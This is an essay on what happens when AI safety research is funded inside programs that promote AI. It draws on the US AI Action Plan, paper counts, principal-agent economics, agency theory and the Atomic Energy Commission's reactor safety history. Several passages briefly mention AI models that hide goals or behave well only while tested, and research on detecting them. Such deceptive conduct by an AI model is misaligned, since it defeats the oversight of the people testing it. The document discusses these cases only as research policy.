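# What happens to AI safety research when it is funded inside programs that promote AI

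## What does it mean to bundle safety research with AI promotion?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. Governments often fund it through promotion programs, whose main purpose is to speed up AI development, spread the use of AI, or gain an advantage over other countries. Safety research funding is bundled when the money comes from a promotion program and officials choose the projects according to that program's aims.

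The United States is a clear example. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of things federal agencies should do to keep the country ahead in AI. The first of its three pillars is titled "Accelerate AI Innovation". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI laws and policies, shows that this pillar includes a section on interpretability, control and robustness alongside sections on less regulation, faster adoption, better datasets, and more robot and drone manufacturing. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a congressional hearing, describes interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as keeping them under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries.

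All of that is recognizable safety research, and the section begins with a safety problem. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so they struggle to predict what it will do next. But the reason given for funding work on this problem comes from the pillar, since breakthroughs would let the country "use AI systems to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". The stated benefit is wider use rather than fewer accidents, though wider use presumably requires fewer accidents. On page 9, the plan recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, start a program on the three topics. Its partners would be the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center. The section does not specify an amount of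 money for any of its recommendations. DARPA (2026) cites the recommendation in its report on AI Forge, the program that now carries it out.

Some safety work, including tests of whether frontier models could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, comes instead under the plan's third pillar, on diplomacy and security. A heading in a strategy document matters only if it affects which proposals are chosen.

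### How public money becomes a project

Government research funding involves six steps. A legislature votes a budget. An agency uses part of it to set up a program, with a goal and someone in charge. Program staff publish a solicitation, a call for proposals that states what applicants may propose and how reviewers will judge it. Reviewers, who are mostly outside scientists at the NSF and mostly government staff at DARPA, score the proposals. An official makes the awards, usually with some freedom to depart from the ranking. Finally, the researchers report their results, and the agency uses those reports when it asks for the next budget.

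A program's aim can affect decisions at every step. In the budget, it ties safety money to AI promotion, so the two grow and shrink together. When the agency sets up the program, the aim influences whom it hires and what it counts as success. In review, a criterion such as national competitiveness can decide between two proposals of equal scientific merit. The official who makes the awards may want a portfolio that fits the aim. If the report form includes a question about adoption, researchers have a reason to pursue it.

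The aim of promoting AI probably affects safety research most through the solicitation, because it influences researchers before they apply. Suppose a solicitation is for results that an agency can put into service within three years, and a researcher wants to find out whether a certain kind of system is too dangerous to put into service at all. That researcher will reshape the idea or take it elsewhere. Agencies record awards, and some record rejections, but nobody records the proposals that researchers decided not to write, so the effect is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate.

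A strategy can lead directly to a solicitation. The Action Plan recommended investment in automated laboratories that scientists operate remotely, and the House Science Committee describes an NSF funding opportunity of up to $100 million as "in line with this recommendation". Researchers can also influence solicitations, since agencies sometimes consult them before writing the call. In AI Forge, universities' answers to a request for information feed directly into the solicitation, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

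### Five degrees of bundling

Safety research can stand closer to promotion or further from it. From the most separate arrangement to the least, the degrees are:

1. A separate body, which exists for safety and has its own staff and agenda. Example: the US AI Safety Institute, as the Biden administration founded it in 2023.
2. A separate budget, which an agency may spend only on safety research and awards on safety criteria. Example: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a 2023 NSF program for research on the safety of machine-learning systems.
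3. A set-aside, a fixed share of a promotion program's budget. Example: the Human Genome Project, which reserved first 3% and later 5% of its money for ethical, legal and social questions.
4. A named theme inside a promotion program. Example: interpretability, control and robustness in the AI Action Plan.
5. A review criterion or a label only. Example: the proposal template of Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, which asks applicants who will build or use AI to describe how robust the system is.

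These arrangements differ in what a safety proposal has to compete against. With a separate budget, it competes against other safety proposals. The same is true of a set-aside, although the amount available depends on the size of the promotion program. A named theme offers weaker protection, since a program manager can move money from one theme to another, and the next strategy can omit the theme altogether. With only a criterion or a label, there may be no safety projects, only a paragraph on safety in many projects about something else. Only funding through a named theme, a criterion or a label is bundled in the full sense. A set-aside is a hybrid, because it comes from promotion money but is reserved for safety.

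An organization can also change its aims while remaining a separate unit. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI (called CAISSI since autumn 2026). It kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The House Science Committee lists new duties alongside that job, including serving as the AI industry's main point of contact in government and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

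### Two definitions, and two grants

How much safety research a program funds depends heavily on what counts as safety research. Narrowly defined, safety research aims mainly to find, understand or reduce harm from AI systems, including systems that do not do what people intend. "Trustworthy AI" is a broader official category that adds fairness, privacy, transparency and reliability. "Responsible AI" means nearly the same thing and can be very broad. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, divides responsible AI into fourteen dimensions, including safety and environmental sustainability.

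Consider two invented grant summaries.

> We will develop training methods that keep a drone's obstacle detector accurate in fog, snow and glare, and test them in flight with an industrial partner.

> We will train language models to pursue a concealed goal, and measure how often auditors can discover that goal from the models' internal activity.

The drone project clearly counts as trustworthy AI, because the category includes reliability. It fails the narrow test because its main aim is a drone that flies in bad weather, and fewer collisions are a by-product. The second project passes both tests, since all it produces is knowledge about how to catch a deceptive model. So an agency could fund ten projects like the first and none like the second, and truthfully report ten grants for trustworthy AI without having funded any safety research in the narrow sense. The wide category also makes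 relabeling easy. Relabeling means describing work in a funder's preferred words without changing what anyone does, as the drone team could do just by adding "trustworthy" to its project's title.

Researchers who count safety papers also have trouble deciding what to include. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) limits safety to work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Robustness research therefore counts as safety if it concerns a large language model, but as reliability work if it concerns a narrow vision model like the drone's. The definition used by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, includes robustness generally, so it would cover the drone. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, which Stanford's scheme puts under responsible AI. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic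 (2020) counted all of this work as safety, including privacy, fairness, ethics and policy. The choice of definition roughly doubles or halves the total. When Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by vocabulary in *Mind the Gap!*, 44.6% used only safety terms, 45.9% used only ethics terms, and 9.5% used both.

Silva uses the narrow definition of safety to count papers but also raises a serious objection to it. The definition classifies well-documented harms, such as a health algorithm that under-refers Black patients, as "bias" and so leaves them to another field. None of the 2,182 safety papers in the study mentions Black communities. Silva grants that the definitions themselves place most work on race under ethics, and so also checks measures that don't depend on the label. I think the narrow category should be used to measure research, not to rank harms. It is practical for studying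 funding because, if all work on trustworthy AI counted as safety, nearly any careful engineering project would qualify, and a shift in what a funder supports would be very hard to see.

### Work that serves both aims

Even the narrow definition overlaps with ordinary capability research, because a system that does what people intend is both safer and more useful. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model toward outputs that the second scores highly. Safety researchers took up RLHF to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It also made language models follow instructions well enough to sell. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, sums up the outcome: "RLHF won and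 dissolved into mainstream ML."

Interpretability also serves both safety and product development. A tool that shows why a model made a mistake helps an auditor decide whether to trust the model and helps an engineer improve the product. The Action Plan can therefore list such work under innovation without contradiction.

Safety research and AI promotion overlap only in part. Stanford HAI reports studies in which improving safety reduced accuracy. Other safety projects don't help promote AI even when they succeed. For example, a test that shows a model can help with a weapon gives its developer a reason to delay the release. Officials who want more AI in use have a reason to fund safety research that supports that goal, but they need a different reason to fund the rest.

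### How much AI research is safety research

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives the broadest estimate of safety's share of AI research, about 2% for 2018–2023, or some 45,000 articles. ETO had analysts label a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. It used the rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its corpus. The estimate uses a broad definition of safety and omits unpublished military and company research.

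A newer figure is about 3%. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the window to 2019–2024, and although ETO does not state the new share, its country tables imply one. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the world total. For AI as a whole, ETO lists 261,681, or 14%. Hence:

(11,829 ÷ 0.21) ÷ (261,681 ÷ 0.14) ≈ 56,000 ÷ 1,870,000 ≈ 3.0%

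The same calculation gives 3.1% for the Chinese figures. Within each country's output, the share is 4.5% for the United States and 1.5% for China, though the lack of Chinese-language articles makes China's figure shaky. Some of the rise from 2% to 3% may come from changes to ETO's corpus between the two releases.

The share is higher at the leading conferences. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used the same method for three large machine-learning conferences. Stanford HAI searched for keywords instead.

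| Count | Definition | Research covered | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Broad | English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | about 3% (derived) |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI | Four general AI conferences, 2025 | about 8%, flat since 2019 |
| Silva | Narrow | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4%, up from 0.5% in 2020 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Narrow | Two conferences, 2026 | 8.3%, up from 0.3% in 2019 |

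The conference rows are hard to reconcile. For 2025, the LessWrong analysis found 744 safety papers at three conferences, while Stanford's keyword search found 641 papers on security and safety at six, including the same three. Stanford's count should be much larger because its category is broader. The mismatch probably comes from the methods, with either the keywords missing many papers or the language model counting too many as safety research.

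These figures are shares of papers, not money, but the LessWrong analysis includes some evidence about funding. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text could be retrieved, 150 had a visible link to a dedicated safety organization or funder. That is a lower bound, and promotion programs did not necessarily fund the rest, but most of the field's recent growth has come from outside dedicated safety organizations and funders. Researchers had also covered the three topics on page 9 of the Action Plan unevenly. In the same data, the conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability, 298 on adversarial robustness and 9 on control from 2019 to 2026, though researchers may publish control work more in preprints and reports than at conferences.

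## Why might a shared budget change which safety work is chosen?

Officials who run a promotion program want safety research both to reduce harm and to get more AI built or used. Greater use is much easier to show, because an agency can count the offices that adopted a tool but not the accidents that were prevented. Economists have studied this kind of problem, mostly in firms, and the standard treatment is the multitask model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991).

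### Paying for two tasks when only one is easy to measure

Holmström and Milgrom begin with a proposal by some reformers to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents replied that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, so a flat salary would be better. Holmström and Milgrom use a model to show when the opponents are right.

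An employer hires a worker who divides effort between two tasks, in amounts t₁ and t₂. The employer cannot see effort, only a measured output for each task, which equals the effort plus a random error:

x₁ = t₁ + ε₁ and x₂ = t₂ + ε₂

The worker's pay is a fixed amount β plus a rate for each measured output:

pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Effort has a personal cost, C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total and rises faster as the total grows. One more unit of effort therefore costs the worker the same on either task, and it earns α₁ on one and α₂ on the other. A worker will do both tasks only if the extra pay is equal, and equal to the extra cost:

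α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

If α₁ is higher, the worker gains by moving effort from task 2 to task 1 until task 2 gets none. The result is this extreme because the model treats effort as fully interchangeable between the tasks. If effort were less interchangeable, task 2 would get less effort but still some.

The employer could simply pay the same rate for both, but measurement error makes that expensive. A worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for pay that depends partly on luck. With independent errors, that compensation comes to

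½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of each error. The noisier the measure of task 2, the more it costs to reward. If nobody can measure task 2 at all, α₂ has to be zero, and then α₁ has to be zero as well if the employer wants any of task 2 done. The best contract is a flat salary, even though the employer could measure task 1 perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom assume here that people do a certain amount of work without extra pay, which seems fair for most teachers and most scientists.

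The conclusion changes when one task makes the other easier. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all. The best rate for task 1 is then

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of task 1 and of task 2. The fraction is the amount of task 2 that the worker gives up for each extra unit of task 1. Suppose both tasks are worth $1 a unit. If each extra unit of task 1 displaces half a unit of task 2, the employer should pay only 50 cents for that unit of task 1. If it adds half a unit of task 2 instead, the employer should pay $1.50. The fraction depends only on the worker's costs. This matters for the arguments in favor of bundling, because the employer may find the two outputs more valuable together, but that alone gives the worker no reason to produce both.

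Employers can also change how they divide tasks among workers. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer can split many small tasks between two identical workers. The best arrangement gives one worker the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak incentives, and the other the easy-to-measure tasks, with strong incentives. This is close to a formal argument for a separate safety budget. They caution, however, that some tasks, such as producing output and maintaining its quality, cannot always be separated.

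### How far a grant resembles a wage

Researchers get a grant before they do the work, not a payment for each unit of harm avoided, so α₁ is better understood as how much a good result improves a researcher's chance of a renewal, another grant or a job. With that change, the model fits fairly well, because a research team has limited time and its funder sees some results much more clearly than others.

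Before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) says he thinks this was likely one of the causes of the spill. Successful exploration is easy to measure. A short delay in repairing a backup part may seem to carry almost no risk, so people under pressure accept the delay.

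Another version of the lecture's model describes relabeling. Suppose the measured output is x = e₁ + e₂, but the employer values only e₁, while e₂ is manipulation, which raises x but produces nothing of value. A higher reward for x brings more of both. Branch managers at Wells Fargo, for example, had strong incentives to sell customers more products, and some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. A funder who rewards applicants for describing their work as trustworthy AI should likewise expect some new research and some existing work under new titles.

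The model fits project selection less well. It describes one worker dividing effort between tasks, while a funder chooses among many teams, some of which do only safety research. If the funder prefers promotion, those teams will lose the competition for funding rather than shift their work toward promotion. Holmström and Milgrom also thought their pay formula best suited periods of a month to a year, and a research program can run much longer. The model also assumes that the employer wants both outputs, which may not be true of a legislature that funds AI promotion.

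### Agencies with several goals

In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies the same reasoning to government, with Congress as the employer and a federal agency as the worker. Biber argues that agencies will systematically do too little about a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure, because officials respond to Congress, which rewards what it can see. This can happen even when industry has no hold over the agency and its officials work hard and share Congress's aims.

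Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. Congress first told it to protect watersheds and produce timber, then added goals such as wildlife and recreation in laws passed in 1960 and 1976. Timber is easier to count than rare animals, and clear-cutting a forest conflicts with keeping it wild. The agency kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s. Biologists began warning in the 1970s that logging threatened the spotted owl, but the agency was slow to gather information about the owl. Larger changes came in the late 1980s and 1990s, after lawsuits under the Endangered Species Act and the arrival of staff from other professions.

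An agency in this position could try to measure the neglected goal better, but Biber gives several reasons why it often doesn't. Some goals are hard to measure, or measuring them costs too much. Government also pays less than private employers, so agencies attract people who are committed to a particular mission and have little interest in tracking another. Old habits and professional training also discourage agencies from measuring the neglected goal.

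Much of this also applies to research funders. The NSF and DARPA have several goals, and they have to justify their budgets to Congress. The problem may occur at two levels, because an agency that needs visible results for Congress will look for researchers who can supply them. One of Biber's remedies applies too. A 1970 law made federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects. Many agencies hired biologists and other specialists to do this, and in time these specialists changed how some agencies worked. Other agencies kept them away from important decisions. A funder could similarly hire program managers with a background in safety research, and would have to decide how much power to give them.

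Congress has sometimes split an agency whose goals conflicted, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Biber thinks this remedy has limited use, because it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. His main objection is weaker for research funders, because a research budget is easy to divide. Two agencies can fund two kinds of AI research without getting in each other's way, unless both need the same scarce computers or people.

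Biber also asks whether there is a problem at all. Some members of Congress pressed the Forest Service to cut more timber, so in a sense the agency was following instructions. Similarly, if legislators mostly want AI adopted quickly, a program that funds little research on deception is working as they intended, and better incentives would not change the result.

Later evidence on agencies is mixed. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) compared a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programs performed worse. The main reason seemed to be that some programs forced an agency to take conflicting stances toward the same people or firms. CAISI could face this difficulty, since it tests AI companies' models and is also the industry's main point of contact. But Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, concluded from a statistical analysis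 and a long case study of offshore oil regulation that combining competing missions can sometimes be better than separating them. The book examined the common explanation that the US housing crash, the Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster happened because regulators with other missions failed. None of this evidence is about research grants, and it supports Biber's argument only as a tendency with exceptions.

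### Five proposals

The choice of budget can change which projects are chosen, as in this invented example. Reviewers score five proposals from 0 to 10 on risk reduction and on mission benefit, meaning how much a proposal helps the program's main aim. Officials of a promotion program weight mission benefit at 0.7 and risk reduction at 0.3.

| Proposal | Mission benefit | Risk reduction | Weighted score |
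|---|---|---|---|
| A. A monitor that permits faster deployment | 8 | 5 | 7.1 |
| B. Robustness to enemy attack | 9 | 4 | 7.5 |
| C. Detecting deception in advanced models | 3 | 9 | 4.8 |
| D. Testing whether a class of systems should be deployed at all | 0 | 8 | 2.4 |
| E. Higher accuracy, described as reliability | 9 | 1 | 6.6 |

The officials fund B and A when the money for two grants is bundled, but C and D when it comes from a separate budget awarded on risk reduction alone.

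| Budget | Projects funded | Total risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled, two grants | B, A | 9 |
| Bundled, three grants | B, A, E | 10 |
| Bundled, four grants | B, A, E, C | 19 |
| Separate, two grants | C, D | 17 |

Bundling changes which projects get funded and buys about half as much risk reduction for the same money. This happens even though nobody in the example is hostile to safety and A and B are useful safety projects. A and B still win at equal weights, scoring 6.5 each against 6 for C. C gets one of the two grants only when the weight on mission benefit falls below about 0.45, and D only when it falls below about 0.27.

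A large enough bundled budget can still do more for safety than a small separate one. With four grants, the officials fund C, and total risk reduction rises to 19, more than the 17 from the separate budget. Someone who cares only about reducing risk should prefer the bundled program if those are the only two options. It reduces risk less per grant, by 4.75 points instead of 8.5, but the extra money may not be available on any other terms. D still gets nothing because it comes last in the bundled ranking, so the officials would fund it only if they could afford all five.

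The benefit of the program's size is also easily lost, because it depends on the last grant. If the legislature cuts the budget by a quarter, from four grants to three, the officials drop C, and total risk reduction falls by nearly half, from 19 to 10.

Relabeling can greatly change what a shared budget achieves. Suppose E's proposal is so persuasive about reliability that reviewers give it 3 for risk reduction instead of the 1 it deserves. Its weighted score rises to 7.2, just above A's. A two-grant program now funds B and E, and the true total for risk reduction falls from 9 to 5. Under the separate budget, the same exaggeration would not change the grants, because E would need a score above 8 to displace D.

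All of this rests on strong assumptions, above all that the scores can be added. Adding them treats nine projects like E as equal to one project like C. That may be reasonable for small, similar harms, but if C were the only way to catch a model that hides its goals, no number of accuracy improvements would replace it. Addition also ignores how projects interact. A and B might find many of the same flaws, and then their total should be lower than 9. C might make D's test results more believable by catching deceptive models that behave well only when tested, and then the two together would be worth more than 17.

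The example also assumes that every project costs the same, that reviewers judge risk reduction accurately (except in the relabeled case), and that researchers submit the same five proposals however the call is worded. In practice, the team behind D might not apply to a promotion program.

The scores also leave out any risk that a project adds. Project A allows faster deployment, which may expose more people to whatever the monitor misses. If that adds 3 points of risk, the four-grant bundled total falls from 19 to 16, below the separate budget's total. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes this effect in a formal model. An AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and slowing capability research can itself reduce the hazard, so it matters whether computing power for safety research comes from capability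 research or from customers. By the same logic, a safety grant that replaces a promotion grant may reduce risk more than one paid for with new money.

### The case for bundling, and how it holds up

The main argument for bundling safety research with AI promotion is that promotion programs have far more money. In 2024 the US government was spending about $3–4 billion a year on AI research, according to Federal News Network's *White House science chief calls for boosting 'modest' federal AI R&D spending*. Dedicated safety programs can be much smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute for protecting society against harms from AI, worth up to £4 million in total. One percent of that US spending would be at least $30 million, roughly six times as much.

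Companies won't necessarily make up the difference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and also benefits firms that did not pay for it, so the market probably supplies too little. That is a good argument for public money, though it applies equally to a separate budget.

In the five-proposal example, the argument from size works once there is money left after funding A, B and E. It is less clear whether real programs have that much. Federal News Network quotes Erwin Gianchandani of the NSF as saying that Congress had cut the agency's budget by about 5–8% that year, and that each year the NSF turns down a couple of billion dollars' worth of projects about as competitive as the ones it funds. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data, had about $30 million for its pilot,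 while its planners had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. AI promotion is popular with politicians, but its budgets run short too, and projects near the bottom of the ranking lose funding first.

A second advantage is access to real systems and the people who use them. Nonnecke welcomes the safety research in the AI Action Plan in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, partly because unpredictable AI is unacceptable in defense and intelligence work. A program run with the armed forces can put researchers in touch with the people who would have to rely on such a system, while an outside safety funder might have to negotiate for every visit. In the multitask model, this is the favorable case, where doing one task makes the other easier. A team that already works on a military system can test its weaknesses with little extra effort, so rewarding the team for useful results also produces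 some safety research. The benefit is greatest for projects like A and B, but it is much less certain for D, because the people who control access may want the system in service.

Building AI systems also uncovers risks that nobody anticipated. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden, said that by building and using AI systems "you actually figure out what the real risks are", and find ways to reduce them. This is probably the best argument for bundling. Besides making safety research cheaper, experience with a system can make the research's results easier to measure, since failures in use produce records that researchers can count. Biber's theory suggests that better measurement would help a neglected goal compete. But the argument only covers dangers that show up during ordinary use and leave time to fix them. A model that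 behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm would produce reassuring records, and projects like C are meant to address that case.

Prabhakar also argued that the public's distrust of AI holds back its use in business and government. If so, promoters have a reason of their own to pay for safety. In the multitask model, this may not be enough, because trust makes safety and promotion more valuable together to the funder but may leave the researcher's incentives unchanged. Those incentives change only if safety work improves something the funder measures, such as adoption. Even then, users may respond to whatever looks trustworthy, which would help E as much as C.

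The last advantage is that people are more likely to use the findings. A project in a promotion program often has a partner waiting for the result, and research that nobody applies reduces no risk. Higher adoption can reverse the result of the example even when the two budgets are the same size. The bundled pair scores 9 and the separate pair 17, so bundling does more for safety if users adopt findings from the separate budget less than 53% as often as findings from the bundled one. A gap that large is plausible for a method that engineers have to build into a product. Partners who joined a program to get AI into service have a strong reason to adopt A's monitor, but a finding from D that a system should stay out of service has to reach someone with the authority to keep it out.

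## What happened in nuclear power, nanotechnology and genomics?

American nuclear engineers got an unwelcome result of this sort in late 1970, when a small model of a reactor's emergency cooling system failed in a test. They were funded by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted nuclear power and could also keep a reactor out of service. Histories and hearing transcripts describe in detail how the AEC treated its safety research. The nanotechnology and human genome programs are less well documented, but they resemble AI funding more closely because they mainly funded research rather than issuing licenses.

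### One agency with two jobs

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, chiefly to make nuclear weapons. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes how the AEC offered to lend companies reactor fuel, charge them only for what they burned, open its laboratories to them and pay part of their development costs. The AEC doubted that companies would invest heavily in long-term research without this help.

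The AEC also paid for safety research. Its Division of Reactor Development decided which experiments to fund, and contractors ran them, many at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and a reactor testing station in Idaho. The fullest account is *Containing the Atom* by Walker (1992), a historian at the agency that later took over reactor regulation, who had full access to its records. The division existed to develop new kinds of reactor, and Walker describes safety research as an important duty that was never its main concern. The AEC's regulatory staff needed the results to judge license applications, but they worked in a different town and had little control over which experiments came first.

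The biggest open question was what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water. A reactor's core stays hot after shutdown because radioactive decay keeps producing heat, at first about 7% as much as before. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the core could melt unless an emergency system flooded it within a minute or so. By 1966 the AEC's advisers had realized that in the larger reactors then on order, a melted core might break through the containment building. Emergency cooling therefore became the main defense against a major release of radioactivity, but nobody had tested it in a working reactor.

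The early figures support the argument that promotion programs bring money to safety research. The AEC's spending on safety research rose from about $24 million in fiscal 1963 to an estimated $35.4 million in fiscal 1966. Part of this money paid for the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a reactor that the AEC planned to build in Idaho and then wreck so it could study the results. A small safety fund with no test site probably could not have attempted this.

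Independent advisers were less happy with how the AEC spent the money. One member of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, Theos Thompson of MIT, thought the program was "approximately ten years behind the times". In 1965 the AEC formed a steering committee to decide which experiments mattered most, but it met fourteen times between August and November without ranking them. Its chairman reported that the AEC's commissioners mainly wanted research to prove that reactors were safe enough to build in cities, close to their customers. Officials from both the research and regulatory sides thought this goal was out of reach for now and a poor reason to do the research. One of them argued that a program to increase safety was worth having even if it couldn't guarantee reaching any particular goal. The commissioners' reasoning resembles the AI Action Plan's case for interpretability research,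 which is that it will allow wider use of AI in national security.

### Money for the breeder

Milton Shaw became head of the AEC's reactor division in 1964, after working on the Navy's reactors and leading the team that built the first American nuclear power plant. In *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, Rofer (2015) recalls the shock when the reactor division at Los Alamos, where Rofer was a young employee, suddenly closed a few years later. Shaw was concentrating the AEC's efforts on the fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The commissioners and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, wanted the breeder soon because they expected a shortage of the uranium that ordinary reactors burn.

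Meanwhile, the Vietnam War was straining the federal budget. Officials at the Bureau of the Budget asked the AEC why safety research should cost more every year when the AEC was already licensing reactors it had judged safe. This is an awkward question for any agency that promotes a technology, since the best argument for more safety research is that important doubts remain. The AEC did make that argument, replying that many issues had to be resolved before the reactors then under construction could run. The Bureau did not cut the safety budget, but it refused the large increases the AEC wanted.

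Shaw then had to divide a tight budget between two kinds of reactor. Annual spending on safety research for light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled kind that power companies were buying, fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million from 1968 to 1971. Spending on breeder safety was $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970. Adding this to the light-water spending gives about $28–30 million a year, so total spending on safety research fell only a little. The larger change, which the total doesn't show, was that money moved from reactors that companies were building near people to one that the AEC hoped to build later.

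Some of the money may not have reached safety research. *Science* reporter Robert Gillette calculated that from 1965 through 1968 the AEC diverted or left unspent $12 million, or 8.5% of what Congress had provided for reactor safety research. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account that sides with the AEC's critics, repeats this figure. These numbers imply that Congress provided about $141 million over the four years, which fits Walker's annual figures.

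The AEC had hoped to have the LOFT reactor ready by 1965, but by early 1970 it did not expect the main tests before late 1974. Walker gives several reasons for the delay. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, managed the project badly. In 1967 the AEC changed LOFT's purpose from watching a core melt to testing emergency cooling, and the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards for the parts. Short budgets contributed too, though Walker thinks they were perhaps not the main cause. A separate safety agency could have made most of these mistakes, but it would have had less reason to treat the tests as something that could wait, as Walker finds the commissioners and Shaw's division did. When the regulatory staff asked for a study of designs that could withstand a melted core even if emergency cooling failed, Shaw and his staff ignored the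 request.

Reactor manufacturers would not fill the gap in safety research. They already tested their own safety systems and shared the cost of some AEC projects, but they considered their designs safe. One industry group complained that the AEC spent too much effort on accidents with "only a remote probability of occurrence". They also suggested that the AEC should pay for the research because it had raised the safety questions.

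### The failed tests and the 1972 hearings

The Idaho tests of November and December 1970 used an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Researchers let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency supply. High steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it left through the same break. The tests cast doubt on the methods engineers were using to predict that emergency cooling would work. They did not show that it would fail in a power plant, because the model had a single cooling loop and real reactors had two to four.

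Oak Ridge researchers also got worrying results when they tested the metal tubes around the fuel. Manufacturers claimed that the tubes would hold up as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F, but the tubes became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. If the tubes shattered and the core collapsed, emergency water might not be able to flow through it.

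At first the AEC kept the Idaho results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. After the news came out, it issued interim safety rules for emergency cooling in June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The task force's chairman learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho would soon lose their jobs unless more money arrived. Staff had also taken apart the test model to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. In June the AEC canceled the Oak Ridge experiments on fuel tubes. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg appealed to the budget office for funds "on a crash basis" and got $2 million, while another senior official thought the agency needed $30–40 million.

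The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at MIT, challenged the interim rules, and in January 1972 the AEC opened national hearings on them. The group's main spokesmen were Daniel Ford, a young economist, and Henry Kendall, a physicist. Neither was an expert on reactors. Much of their strongest evidence came from people who worked for the AEC or its laboratories:

- Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the AEC's reactor standards staff had warned before the rules came out that computer predictions of emergency cooling were too uncertain for licensing. Colmar told the hearing that the rules were "a triumph of hope over reason".
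- P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, said that many colleagues had similar doubts, and read out twenty-eight names.
- J. Curtis Haire, who managed the Idaho safety program for its new contractor, said that Shaw's office reviewed the program's reports before publication. In reports on the failed tests, the contractor had to cut almost all discussion of what they meant for real reactors.

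Haire believed that Shaw's division wanted to avoid answering public questions about nuclear safety. Shaw accepted the word "censoring", if the questioner wanted to use it, but defended the practice by saying that reports should contain facts, not speculation. That rule is reasonable for laboratory reports in general, but here it removed the part that a regulator most needed to read.

Criticism could also damage a career. Rosen lost his post as branch chief and became an adviser, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire later moved to another job, amid denials that this was a reprisal. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, the director of Oak Ridge could protect staff who had displeased Shaw only by moving them to parts of the laboratory outside Shaw's control.

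The hearings showed that doubts had been suppressed, but they provided less evidence on whether the reactors were dangerous. Most of the AEC's regulators thought the designs were basically sound, and Walker notes that the remaining problems with emergency cooling eventually proved solvable. The final rules, which the AEC issued in December 1973, were only slightly stricter than the interim ones.

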